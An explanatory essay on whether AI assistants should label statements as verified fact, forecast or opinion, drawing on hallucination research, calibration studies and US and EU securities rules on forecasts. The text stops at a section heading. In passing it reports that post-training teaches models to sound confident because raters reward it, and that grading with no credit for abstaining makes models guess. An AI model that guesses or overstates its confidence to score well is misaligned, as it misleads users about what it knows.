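# Should AI Assistants Be Required to Separate Verified Fact from Forecast and Opinion?

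## What is being asked of AI assistants

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products that use language models to answer users' questions in conversation. Their answers usually mix checked facts, forecasts and opinions in one paragraph. One proposal for regulating assistants would require them to show users which statements are which. Newspapers have long printed news and comment on separate pages, and companies listed on US exchanges label their projections.

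Personal finance shows the difficulty well, because even a short piece of financial advice tends to mix the three, and because people already take such questions to assistants. Barnes (2026), in *AI is becoming buyers' go-to loan research tool despite trust gap*, reports that 58% of prospective home buyers in Australia research their loan options with AI. In the United States, a Gallup poll from spring 2026 found that about one in five people who had sought financial advice in the past year had turned to AI, as Morga (2026), in *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance*, reported. Suppose, then, that a borrower asks an assistant "Should I fix my mortgage rate now?" and receives this invented answer:

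1. The central bank held its rate at 4% at its last meeting.
2. Lender X has the cheapest two-year fix.
3. Two rate cuts are likely by next summer.
4. Because inflation has fallen for five months, rates will fall.
5. A two-year fix suits you better than a five-year one.
6. Five-year fixes are overpriced.

Sentence (1) rests on a public record. Checking (2) requires comparing every lender's prices on the day the question was asked. No evidence yet exists that could settle (3), and (4) ties a prediction to a published inflation series. Sentence (5) depends on the borrower's income, plans and tolerance for risk, and (6) depends on a view of what a fair price would be. The wording shows almost none of these differences. All six sentences are short and declarative, only (3) includes a hedge ("likely"), and (2) would read the same if Lender X had withdrawn its deal that morning.

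### How an assistant produces a sentence

A language model writes text one fragment at a time. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model on a very large body of text until it gives high probability to the words that actually come next. Post-training, the second stage, trains it to answer questions, largely by rewarding the answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. To answer the borrower's question, the model computes likely continuations and writes one of them. This basic procedure does not distinguish a recorded interest rate from a guess about next summer.

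Some of the resulting statements, usually called hallucinations, are fluent, specific and false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats them as ordinary statistical error. A model that wrote only valid statements could also be used to sort valid statements from invalid ones, so the paper argues that the rate of false output must be at least roughly twice the rate of sorting errors. Spelling mistakes are rare because spelling follows patterns that make sorting easy, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked one open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

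A chatbot cannot work out the price of Lender X's two-year fixed-rate mortgage from patterns in language, just as it cannot work out a person's birthday that way. When the UK consumer organisation Which? asked several chatbots for the best savings rates, ChatGPT named a product that does not exist, Copilot quoted inaccurate rates, and the others could not identify the best ones.

Post-training should remove such guesses, but it removes only some. Kalai and colleagues argue that the rest survive because of how developers grade their models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure outscores an otherwise identical model that abstains. They propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer in advance. If a wrong answer loses nine points, a right one gains one point and an abstention scores zero, then answering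 raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 90%.

Some tests now work roughly this way. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* penalises wrong answers but not refusals. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not among all its answers. The lowest rate is 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. The model with the most correct answers, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, gets 79% right and has a net score of 67, which implies about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions, or more than half of those it did not get right. Answering many questions correctly and recognising when not to answer are evidently separate skills, and users cannot tell from a product's prose which of them it has.

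Researchers disagree about whether developers could ever eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. If the proof is correct, the practical aim becomes managing and disclosing errors. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed database and a calculator, and otherwise wrote "I don't know". That is true, but few people would use such a system to think about a mortgage. An assistant that answers a wider range of questions will still mix some false statements with true ones.

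A model's information can also be out of date. Every model has a training cutoff, the date its training data ends. If the central bank has met since then, the model can produce sentence (1) from memory only by repeating an older decision. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first benchmark report from the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers ten weeks in which staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day. Many of the answers were accurate, but some chatbots presented old figures as current or missed a change in policy. Which? also found Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoting capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024.

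The common remedy is retrieval, in which the assistant looks up documents while answering and uses them to write its reply, often adding links. This helps a great deal with (1) and could help with (2), but it does not amount to checking. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers to news questions from the free versions of four assistants. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, including links to pages that did not contain the claim, which the Finnish broadcaster Yle called "ceremonial citations". Gemini accounted for much of the total, with such problems in 72% of its answers against less than 25% for each of the others. These figures are dated, because developers have since replaced the models that the journalists tested in May and June 2025. But showing a source is still different from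 having checked a sentence against it, and any rule that uses the word "verified" will have to address that difference.

### Confidence in the model and confidence on the page

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. A well-calibrated weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days will see rain on about seventy of them.

Language models carry some usable information about how likely their answers are to be right. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, an older model, on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities it assigned to the options matched its accuracy closely after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. More of this information is lost when a model states its confidence in words. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang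 and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 open models' ratings of their confidence in each answer, from 0 to 10, with the probabilities the models computed internally. On individual questions, the average correlation between the two was only 0.135. Stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of about 29 percentage points in models tuned to follow instructions, the kind that assistants use, compared with 19 in untuned models.

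Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found much the same ordering across seven languages. Internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by confidence expressed in words and then confidence stated as a number. They also argue that readers of different languages understand the same hedge differently, so a translated "likely" in sentence (3) may not convey the same degree of confidence everywhere. Both studies relied mainly on questions with fixed answers, and Zhang and colleagues tested no closed commercial models, so neither study shows how well a current assistant would rate its own interest-rate forecast. They do give a reason to test a model's description of its own certainty further before using it as the label.

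*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes the confident tone of AI assistants to post-training, in which raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and models learn to give the answers raters reward. Assistants also seldom decline to answer. In the EBU and BBC study, they refused 17 of 3,113 questions. A BBC evaluator complained that one assistant had filled a gap with explanation when a good journalist would have made clear the limits of what was known.

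### Three things a law might demand

A legislature could require a general notice, a single standing warning for the whole product such as "outputs may be inaccurate". Many assistants already display one, and a vetoed New York bill would have made a notice compulsory. Such a notice costs little, but it applies equally to all six sentences of the mortgage answer, so the borrower learns that something may be wrong but not what.

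A label shows what kind of statement a particular sentence is. Sentence (1) might be labelled "verified fact" if a person or system had checked it against a named source, here the central bank's announcement, using a stated procedure. Sentence (3) might be labelled "forecast" because it concerns a question that is still open but that later events can settle. "Opinion" would cover advice and judgements of value or quality that no single observation can settle. Labels require far more work from the provider than a notice does, because a system has to sort every sentence and check some of them, within seconds and at enormous volume.

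A duty of care over wording would instead set a standard for how providers produce and phrase statements, and might not add any visible label. The best-known argument in this direction is Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024). It describes "careless speech" by language models as a new type of harm whose risks are cumulative and long-term, and proposes a legal duty for providers. According to the University of Oxford's summary (2024), the duty would include openness about training data and the limits of models, as well as fact checking and confidence scoring built into outputs. Under such a duty, the provider might have to reword (3), for instance by saying whose expectation it is and how uncertain it is, without marking it as a forecast.

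Requiring assistants to separate verified fact from forecast and opinion means requiring them to label their statements. The other two demands, a general notice and a duty of care, still matter here. A general notice is easier to provide, so labels are worth requiring only if they work better. Labels without some duty of care could make things worse, because marking an unchecked sentence "verified" would mislead readers more than leaving it unmarked.

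### The case for a duty and the case against

The case for a duty starts with people acting on these answers when they cannot see what each sentence is based on and the tone gives no cue. In a survey of 1,500 users in the US and UK, F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) found that 35.5% rarely or never check responses that sound confident, though F-Secure sells security products, so the figure deserves some caution. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, observed that users follow incorrect automated advice partly "because they overlook cues signalling errors". The mortgage answer contains hardly any such cues. Only 3% of US adults in the Gallup poll trusted AI "a great deal" on money, but general distrust does not solve the problem, because a borrower who doubts the whole answer equally will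 discount the central bank's published rate along with the guess about next summer. The borrower needs a way to tell which sentences to doubt, and the provider is far better placed to supply one.

Opponents can answer that the categories blur, that labels can mislead, and that the state would be compelling speech. Sentence (4) is half record and half prediction, so a single label would be wrong about one half. Professionals may also draw the lines differently. In the EBU and BBC study, the share of answers with serious confusion of opinion and fact ran from 1% at one broadcaster to 17% at another, although some of the spread is because the broadcasters rated different sets of answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) treats whether an AI label raises or lowers scepticism as an open empirical question, and a "verified" label on (1) could easily lend authority to an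 unlabelled (2). Requiring labels also raises a problem of principle, and in the United States a constitutional one, because the government would be telling a speaker how to characterise its own statements, on contested subjects as well as on interest rates. Unlabelled answers also may not leave people worse informed. The UK's AI Security Institute found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot gained about as much knowledge as people who used internet search.

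The broadcasters found significant problems with sourcing in 31% of all answers, with accuracy in 20%, and with separating opinion from fact in 6%. For news questions, at least, ensuring that claims labeled "verified" have been checked would probably help more than marking opinions as opinions. The balance may well be different for mortgage questions, which involve more prediction and advice than most news questions do.

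US securities law is a natural place to look for a standard, because it has dealt for decades with speakers whose forecasts are useful but often wrong. A company's managers usually know more than outsiders about next year's sales, so investors want to hear what they expect. Punishing every failed forecast would silence managers, but they could pass off falsehoods as predictions if the law excused every forecast. Congress and the courts have settled on rules between these extremes, including a safe harbor, which protects a speaker from liability if stated conditions are met. These rules fit AI assistants only loosely. A company talks mainly about its own business, in a limited number of documents that lawyers can review before publication. An assistant answers questions about other people's businesses, banks and mortgages, and normally nobody reviews the answer before the person who asked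 reads it.

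## How securities law treats forecasts

### From a ban to the 1979 rules

Until the early 1970s the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, barred companies from including forecasts in their filings. Officials considered projections inherently unreliable and expected unsophisticated investors to give them too much weight, according to the agency's own history of its policy in *Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* (1994), a request for comment. Congress had mainly historical information in mind when it wrote the Securities Act of 1933, which covers disclosures when companies sell new securities, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which covers their ongoing reporting.

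*Forecasting* (Sommer, 1974), a speech by a serving SEC commissioner, quotes Harry Heller, a former member of the agency's staff, on company forecasts. In 1961 Heller compared the Securities Act to the hero of the police series *Dragnet*, who wanted only facts. He argued that investors could predict the future from those facts as well as anyone, and that no professional training made anybody clairvoyant, so a company's forecast implied an expertise that did not exist. He thought forecasts were most dangerous when companies laid them out like income statements, because the format made them seem authentic.

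The ban kept forecasts out of filings, but Sommer noted that executives still published them in shareholder letters and press releases, and often gave them only to institutions and favoured analysts. The accounts were also less purely historical than Heller's argument assumed, since a factory's stated value depends partly on what the company will later get out of it. Homer Kripke, a law professor, compared the SEC to a general staff that gave field commanders reliable information about World War II instead of its estimates of the enemy's strength.

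The policy changed slowly. An SEC study group accepted in 1969 that most investment decisions rest on estimates of future earnings, but it still opposed lifting the ban. After hearings in 1972, the agency announced that it would permit projections without requiring them. Its 1975 proposals would have made companies publish their old projections beside the actual results, a practice Sommer had called one of the surest ways to improve the integrity of forecasts. Commenters objected to the proposals, and the SEC withdrew them all in 1976. The advisory committee that took up the subject next recommended only that the agency encourage such comparisons.

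The committee wanted investors who sued over a forecast to prove that it lacked good faith or a reasonable basis. The SEC feared that this burden "could be insurmountable" and offered an alternative draft that required the company to prove both good faith and a reasonable basis. Many commenters replied that putting the burden of proof on companies would discourage forecasting and might be worse than having no rule.

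In 1979, the SEC left investors with the burden of proving that a forecast was fraudulent. Under Rule 175 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), a forecast in a company's filings or annual report does not count as fraudulent unless someone shows that the company lacked a reasonable basis for it or did not disclose it in good faith. Rule 3b-6 (Code of Federal Regulations, *Liability for certain statements by issuers*) applies the same test under the 1934 Act.

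Suppose a listed company's managers write in its annual report, "we expect revenue of $500 million next year". Revenue comes in at $320 million, the share price falls and investors sue. Under Rule 175, the investors must show that the managers had no reasonable grounds for the figure or did not believe it. The shortfall alone does not prove either, so the case depends on how the managers arrived at the figure.

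Judges were already asking that question in the cases Sommer described. In *Dolgow v. Anderson*, Judge Weinstein found no fraud in forecasts by Monsanto's executives, because staff at every level had prepared and reviewed the estimates honestly. In *Beecher v. Able*, Judge Motley ruled against Douglas Aircraft, whose prospectus had predicted that net income for 1966, if any, would be "nominal". The company then lost $52 million. Motley found that it should have disclosed, among other things, how accurate its earlier forecasts had been.

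A reasonableness test protects careful forecasters, but usually only after an expensive stage of the lawsuit called discovery, in which the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses. Before then, a judge can seldom decide whether a forecast had a reasonable basis. *Special Circumstances and Issues* recounts that many companies continued to avoid forecasts for fear of lawsuits. Skinner (1995), in *Do the SEC's Safe Harbor Provisions Encourage Forward-Looking Disclosures?*, cited recent surveys in which chief executives gave the same reason for not issuing them.

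### Warnings that "bespeak caution"

Judges had meanwhile developed a protection that depends on a document's wording rather than on the care taken in preparing it. In *Polin v. Conductron* (1977), a federal appeals court found that a company's hedged language about its prospects "bespoke caution" and so did not amount to fraud. Other courts adopted the phrase, and by the early 1990s the bespeaks-caution doctrine had become a general rule that specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading.

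The best-known application of the "bespeaks caution" doctrine concerns the Taj Mahal, a casino that Donald Trump was building in Atlantic City. The bond prospectus stated a belief that the casino would earn enough to cover its debt payments, but also warned that it was unfinished, had no operating history and might not earn enough. Bondholders sued when the business failed to pay, and the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of their case in *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* (1993).

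*The Statutory Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements*, a 1998 article by Rosen, a lawyer who defended companies in such suits, sets out the court's reasoning. The judges assumed that the forecast was unreasonable or even made in bad faith, and held that this did not matter. Investors can sue only over a material misstatement, one that changes the "total mix" of information for a reasonable investor. Someone who has read concrete reasons why the casino might not cover its debts cannot reasonably rely on the statement that it will. The forecast is therefore immaterial as a matter of law, and the judge can dismiss the case without discovery.

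The doctrine does not protect a forecast accompanied only by boilerplate warnings, which stay the same whatever the company is forecasting. No warning excuses a false statement about the past or present. If the prospectus had claimed that the building was already finished, its warnings about future earnings would not have excused that claim.

### What the 1995 Act covers

Congress built on both the SEC's rules and the judges' doctrine when it passed the *Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995*. Rosen reports that its negotiators concluded that fear of lawsuits had "muzzled" corporate management. They also wanted judges to be able to end weak cases early. The resulting safe harbor appears twice in title 15 of the U.S. Code, in almost the same words. Section 78u-5 applies to claims under the 1934 Act, and section 77z-2, *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*,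 applies to claims under the 1933 Act.

Congress defined forward-looking statements by listing them. The list includes projections of revenue, income, dividends and other financial items, management's plans for future operations, and statements of future economic performance. It also includes the assumptions behind any of these, and reports by outside reviewers whom the company hires to assess its forecasts. "We expect revenue of $500 million next year" plainly qualifies as a revenue projection. The list covers what companies predict about themselves, so a forecast like sentence (3), which predicts two rate cuts by next summer, would most naturally qualify as an assumption, such as one behind a bank's projection of its lending income.

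Including assumptions creates a problem because an assumption may be about the present. If the company explains its $500 million forecast by saying that its largest customer has signed a contract through 2028, and no such contract exists, it has misstated a fact. Rosen expected courts not to protect such a falsehood even when a company presents it as an assumption, and the congressional negotiators held the same view. Courts have had more trouble with single sentences that mix claims about the present and the future.

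The safe harbor covers few speakers. It protects a company only if the company already files regular reports with the SEC. It also covers the company's officers, directors and employees when they speak for it, an outside reviewer it has hired, and an underwriter (a firm that helps sell its securities) working from information the company supplied. These sections would not protect an unconnected analyst, newspaper or AI assistant that published the same $500 million forecast.

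Congress also excluded many statements by covered companies from protection. The main exclusions are forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public, and forecasts in financial statements that follow generally accepted accounting principles, such as ordinary audited accounts. Other exclusions cover tender offers, investment companies, penny stocks and partnerships. A company also loses protection for forecasts about its own business if, in the previous three years, it was convicted of certain crimes or came under an order for securities fraud. Many of the exclusions concern speakers with a bad record or investments with little history to judge them by. If the invented company put its $500 million sentence in the prospectus for its first share sale, the statute would not protect it, even with excellent warnings. Its lawyers could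 still argue the older bespeaks-caution doctrine, which the negotiators said they did not intend to replace.

Under the accounting exclusion, where a forecast appears can matter as much as what kind of statement it is. A bank's loan-loss reserve is an estimate of how much its borrowers will fail to repay, but a reader who sees it in audited accounts may well take it for a fact. Rosen writes that banks are often sued over these estimates and had hoped for protection, but did not get it.

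### Three routes to protection

A covered speaker needs to satisfy only one of three conditions.

The caution route requires the company to identify the statement as forward-looking and to attach "meaningful cautionary statements" that name "important factors that could cause actual results to differ materially" from the forecast. The invented company might write: "This revenue figure is a forward-looking statement. One customer provides 40% of our sales, and its contract ends in June. If it leaves, revenue could fall far below our forecast." If the customer leaves and investors sue, a judge should dismiss the claim. A judge should probably also dismiss it if a flood, which the warning doesn't mention, closes the factory instead. Rosen reads the case law and the negotiators' report to mean that a company need not list every important factor, or even the one that causes the shortfall.

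A bare statement that "actual results may differ" does not count as a "meaningful" warning. The original House bill would have accepted one, but Congress dropped that version. Congress also rejected an SEC proposal to make companies name the factors "most likely" to cause results to differ from the forecast. Courts have had to work out what "meaningful" requires. In *Asher*, one court ordered discovery on whether the warnings were adequate, according to a commentary from the law firm Paul, Weiss.

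The immateriality route protects a forecast that would not matter to a reasonable investor. The $500 million figure would rarely qualify, because investors use revenue forecasts to value shares. "We are well positioned for growth" might qualify. Rosen collects many such phrases that judges have dismissed as empty optimism. Judge Posner wrote that a vague claim that an auction was going well would not make a reasonable investor's heart "flutter". A company can therefore be vague without a warning, but it needs another defence if it gives a number. A legislature that copied this route for AI assistants would give providers a reason to replace "two rate cuts by next summer" with "rates may ease", which is safer for the provider but less useful to the borrower.

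Under the knowledge route, even without a label or a warning, the company escapes liability unless the investors prove actual knowledge, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or misleading. Suppose the finance chief took the $500 million from a spreadsheet that counted one contract twice, and never checked it. That is careless and perhaps reckless, but it is not actual knowledge, so the investors lose. They would probably win if the finance chief had already read a message saying the largest customer had left. A claim against the company also requires that an executive officer made or approved the statement with that knowledge, so a junior analyst's knowledge is not enough. Rosen points out that this standard is unusually protective, since courts otherwise allow securities fraud claims over reckless statements.

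A forecast with no label can still be protected by the knowledge route, but companies write warnings because they can end a case sooner. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a case under the safe harbor, the judge must consider the undisputed warnings that accompanied the forecast. If the company asks for judgment without a trial on the same ground, the judge must also halt most discovery until ruling on the request. A company with good warnings can therefore hope to end the case on the documents alone, without having to argue about what its executives knew.

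### Speech, updating and who can still sue

Executives often give forecasts on calls with analysts, where reading out a page of risks would be impractical. Congress therefore wrote a less demanding version of the caution route for the company and its people. The chief executive can say that the $500 million figure is a forward-looking statement, that actual results might differ materially, and that the latest annual report discusses the reasons. That report must be readily available and must contain warnings that meet the standard for written forecasts. In *Wenger v. Lumisys*, a court declined to require this formula with every forecast on a call, and quoted the expectation in a Senate report that speakers would give one notice at the start of a discussion of future events.

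This arrangement seems to suit chat, where an assistant could label a forecast in a few words and link to the reasons it might be wrong. But the linked page would have to address that particular forecast, so a general notice would not be enough.

If the invented company forecasts $500 million in March and unexpectedly loses its largest customer in May, the 1995 Act's safe harbor does not require it to update the forecast. Rosen reads the provision as leaving earlier law unchanged, so any duty to update would have to come from elsewhere. Courts generally required a company to correct a statement that turned out to have been wrong when made, but not a reasonable one that later events made inaccurate. The Third Circuit made that distinction less clear in *Weiner v. Quaker Oats* (1997) by letting investors pursue a claim that the company should have revised its published debt guideline when it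 was planning an acquisition that would sharply increase its borrowing.

The protection applies only "in any private action", so the SEC can still bring a case over a forecast that investors cannot sue over, no matter how good the warnings were. The 1995 Act also left investors free to sue under state law, but in 1998 Congress barred most state-law class actions over nationally traded shares.

Rosen blamed the state-law gap for the safe harbor's weak early results. With three colleagues, he studied filings by more than 60 companies and found that the Act had done little to increase written forecasts. A Stanford study of high-technology companies reached the opposite conclusion. Rosen complained that it named no companies and quoted no documents, which made it impossible to check, but his own side had clients with an interest in further legislation. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024),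 a law firm's compliance guide, describes both sharing projections and facing lawsuits over failed ones as routine for reporting companies. Companies evidently do forecast under this system, but it is hard to tell how much of that is due to the safe harbor.

### Can a good warning protect a lie?

The finance chief might know, while writing the $500 million sentence, that revenue cannot exceed $350 million, yet surround the sentence with specific and accurate warnings. The knowledge route would not protect the forecast in that case, but lawyers have argued since before the Act passed about whether the caution route would.

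The wording favours the company, because Congress joined the routes with "or" and mentioned the speaker's state of mind only in the knowledge route. Congress also wanted judges to be able to dismiss cases without looking into what executives believed. Rosen adds a policy argument from the *Trump* case, that no reasonable investor relies on a forecast after reading specific reasons why it may fail, so the forecaster's sincerity makes no difference. Rosen also argues that nobody outside the company knows at the start of a lawsuit whether its managers lied. If an allegation of lying were enough to open discovery, investors would make it in every case and honest companies would pay for the search. Rosen accepts that some dishonest companies will escape, but thinks Congress struck the right balance.

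Opponents of the bill objected that it would protect deliberate falsehoods from liability. There is also a good reply to the *Trump* reasoning, which is that investors learn from warnings how far the result might stray from the company's expectation, but not that the company expects something else. An investor who reads about the customer's expiring contract may discount the $500 million somewhat, but will still start from that figure. If warnings removed all reliance on forecasts, investors would have no use for forecasts and Congress would have had little reason to encourage them. In *In re SeeBeyond Technologies* (2003), a federal district court in California accepted a version of this argument. It held that a warning attached to a knowingly false forecast can be meaningful only if it discloses the speaker's disbelief or the reasons the forecast is false.

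Appeals courts have mostly followed the statute's wording. The Eleventh Circuit did so in *Harris v. Ivax* (1999), as did the Second Circuit in *Slayton v. American Express* (2010). Also in 2010, the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the California court, held in *In re Cutera* that the speaker's state of mind is irrelevant when a forecast is accompanied by meaningful cautionary statements.

Lies protected by the safe harbor may be rarer than the opponents feared, because people who know that a forecast is false usually know some present fact that makes it false. Rosen describes a company that publishes optimistic sales projections for a drug and omits that the Food and Drug Administration has already told it the drug is unsafe. Rosen thinks the safe harbor would presumably not apply, because the company has concealed an existing fact. By the same logic, the finance chief could not safely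 warn that the largest customer "could" leave if it had already left. The hardest cases are those in which the speaker does not believe the number but has not concealed any particular fact.

A legislature that borrowed the caution route for AI assistants would face a version of this dispute. If a provider's own tests showed that its model's interest-rate forecasts were no better than chance, the legislature would have to decide whether good warnings were enough to let the provider keep showing those forecasts to borrowers.

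### A duty to separate

The EU has a rule much closer to the one proposed for AI assistants. Its Market Abuse Regulation requires people who produce or pass on investment recommendations to take reasonable care to present them objectively, as the Swedish financial regulator explains in Finansinspektionen's *Investment recommendations*. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/958* (2016), which has applied since July 2016. Article 3 requires the producer of a recommendation to:

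- distinguish facts clearly from "interpretations, estimates, opinions and other types of non-factual information";
- indicate all substantially material sources clearly and prominently;
- use reliable sources, or indicate any doubt about a source's reliability;
- label all projections, forecasts and price targets clearly and prominently, and indicate the material assumptions behind them;
- show the date and time at which the recommendation was completed.

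An analyst covering the invented company could comply by writing: "Revenue last year was $430 million, according to the annual report. Forecast: we expect $500 million next year, assuming the largest customer renews in June." The note would also include its date and time. The assumption gives readers much the same information as the American company's warning about that customer, but it is easier to use because they can check in June whether the customer renewed and, if not, discard the forecast.

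Banks, independent analysts and people who present themselves as experts have further duties under Article 4. They must explain their valuation methods and include a sensitivity analysis, which shows how the conclusion changes with the assumptions. They must also list their recommendations from the previous 12 months, with the price targets they set and the market prices at the time. Readers can use this list to start building the kind of track record that the SEC gave up on in 1976, though the list does not score the old targets.

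If giving the sources and date in a short or spoken recommendation would be disproportionate, the Commission's rules let the producer tell people where to find them free of charge instead. Article 3 makes no such allowance for separating facts from opinions or labelling forecasts. Under the American rule for spoken forecasts, the executive must likewise identify the forecast aloud but can leave the risk factors to a document. Both sets of rules keep the label with the forecast and allow the detail to appear elsewhere, which would also work on a phone screen.

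The Regulation concerns shares, bonds and other financial instruments, so it would not cover the mortgage answer. Some of its provisions also assume human authors. Article 2, for instance, requires a recommendation to give the name and job title of everyone involved in producing it. Other provisions describe things that assistants do every day, such as summarizing someone else's recommendation. Anyone who passes on such a summary must identify it as a summary, name the original and keep the summary clear and not misleading.

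Under Article 3, the producer of a recommendation needs reliable sources and must be able to substantiate the recommendation if the regulator asks, but nobody has to check a fact before presenting it as one. A statement can therefore be classed as fact and still be wrong. Labelling sentence (1) a "verified fact" would give the borrower a stronger assurance than the Article 3 category does.

British newspapers accept a shorter version of the duty. Under the code of the Editors' Code of Practice Committee (2026), the press may campaign and take sides but "must distinguish clearly between comment, conjecture and fact". The duty is contractual and binds only publishers that have joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which rules on complaints. This clause has no public-interest exception, though several others do. IPSO can order a publisher to print a correction or the ruling,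 and in extreme cases can fine it.

*The Editors' Codebook* (Editors' Code of Practice Committee, 2026) describes two rulings that show how IPSO applies the clause. The *Rutherglen Reformer* reported as fact that a leaflet about Jehovah's Witnesses made false claims. IPSO upheld a complaint because the newspaper had not established that the claims were false and was only repeating what the leaflet's critics believed. Attributing the view to them would have been enough. IPSO rejected a complaint about a *Daily Mail* columnist who called the London borough of Tower Hamlets "a virtual Muslim monoculture", because the presentation and tone made it clear that the piece was an opinion column.

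A newspaper can therefore satisfy the clause without marking individual sentences, since readers can tell from the page and style of a column how to take everything in it. An assistant has no comment page to provide that context. The code's middle category, conjecture, is also broader than forecasts. It includes unproven claims about the present, and would fairly describe sentence (2) if nobody had compared the lenders' prices that day.

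The European rule requires forecasts to be labelled, whereas the American rule only encourages labelling by offering legal protection. If the invented company publishes its $500 million figure with no label or warning, it breaks no requirement of the safe harbor. It does lose the protection given to labelled forecasts with warnings, so if the forecast fails, its remaining protection depends on investors being unable to prove what its executives knew. If revenue reaches $500 million, nobody has any reason to sue. An analyst in Paris who recommends the shares based on the same unlabelled figure breaches Article 3 on the day of publication, even if the forecast proves right.

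## Sorting sentences into fact, forecast and opinion

A labelling rule can work only if different people, and different systems, usually put the same label on the same sentence. Wording is a tempting basis for the decision, since software can find "will", "likely" and "I think" at almost no cost. But a provider could then change the label by changing a few words, while the borrower relied on exactly the same claim as before. It is better to look at what would settle the claim:

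- If someone could settle it today from a record, a measurement or a price list, it is a factual claim.
- If it concerns something that has not happened yet, so that only later events can settle it, it is a forecast.
- If no single observation could ever settle it, because the answer depends on values or on how much weight to give competing considerations, it is an opinion.

A sentence that joins claims of different kinds is a mixed statement, and the provider should split it before labelling the parts.

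Assistants will produce many factual claims that nobody has checked, and these fit none of the proposal's three labels. Calling them "verified" would be false, and calling them "opinion" would suggest there was nothing to check. A drafter therefore needs a fourth label, such as "unchecked claim".

American judges already use something close to this test for forecasts. In *Harris v. Ivax Corporation*, Judge Cox (1999) rejected the argument that a statement in the present tense cannot be a forecast. The drug maker Ivax had announced that its unusual challenges "are now behind us", which only later results could confirm. But Cox also classed the claim that Ivax's "fundamental business" was intact as a forecast, while conceding that it concerned the company's present condition. That reading is too broad for labels, because later events provide evidence about almost any claim about the present,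 and a provider could therefore call nearly everything a forecast. The drafter should ask whether the event or condition described has occurred yet, not whether better evidence will emerge later.

### The mortgage answer, sentence by sentence

| Sentence | What would settle it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (1) The central bank held its rate at 4% at its last meeting | The bank's published decision | Verified fact, once someone has checked it |
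| (2) Lender X has the cheapest two-year fix | A comparison of all lenders' prices today | Unchecked claim, until someone makes the comparison |
| (3) Two rate cuts are likely by next summer | The bank's decisions between now and then | Forecast |
| (4) Because inflation has fallen for five months, rates will fall | The inflation figures for one half, later decisions for the other | Mixed statement: split it |
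| (5) A two-year fix suits you better than a five-year one | No single observation | Opinion, with its reasons labelled separately |
| (6) Five-year fixes are overpriced | Nothing, until the assistant names a standard of comparison | Opinion, unless it names one |

Sentence (1) gives little trouble, apart from the word "last", which refers to a different meeting every few weeks.

Sentence (2) is factual only if "cheapest" has a fixed meaning, because one lender may charge the lowest interest rate while another costs less after fees on this borrower's loan. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) gives a very similar example, in which a chief executive says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. Her statement is false if a competitor released a sharper one a month earlier, even if she doesn't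 know about it. By the same reasoning, (2) is false if another lender undercut Lender X this morning, even if the assistant hasn't seen the new offer.

Sentence (3) is the clearest forecast of the six, though some readers may take it as a report of what financial markets expect, which would be a claim about the present. The provider has to decide which meaning it intends.

In (4), "because" adds a claim that neither a fact label nor a forecast label would cover: that the central bank will respond to falling inflation by cutting rates. The bank might instead hold rates because wages are rising fast. The reasoning could be poor even if the inflation figures are accurate, so a "verified" label on the figures must not appear to cover the inference. A better version would be: "Inflation has fallen for five months. Forecast: rates will fall by next summer, assuming the bank responds to inflation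 as it has before." This version also gives a date, because without one nobody could show that the forecast had failed.

Sentence (5) is an opinion, though the advice it gives depends on a forecast. A two-year fix looks attractive if rates will be lower when the borrower has to take out the next one. In five years anyone will be able to calculate which choice would have cost less, but that won't settle whether the advice was right, because a cautious borrower may sensibly pay extra to know the monthly payment for five years. The borrower can still check several of the things the advice depends on.

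Sentence (6) has the same grammar as (2), but its meaning depends on what five-year fixes are being compared with. If it means that they are overpriced compared with what the same lenders charge elsewhere, it is a factual claim. If it means that they will cost more than a series of two-year fixes, it is a forecast. If it means that lenders are taking more profit than they should, it is an opinion. Treating every unexplained "overpriced" as an opinion would reward vagueness. The rule should require the provider to state the comparison, and allow the opinion label only where a value judgement remains.

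### How courts divide a mixed statement

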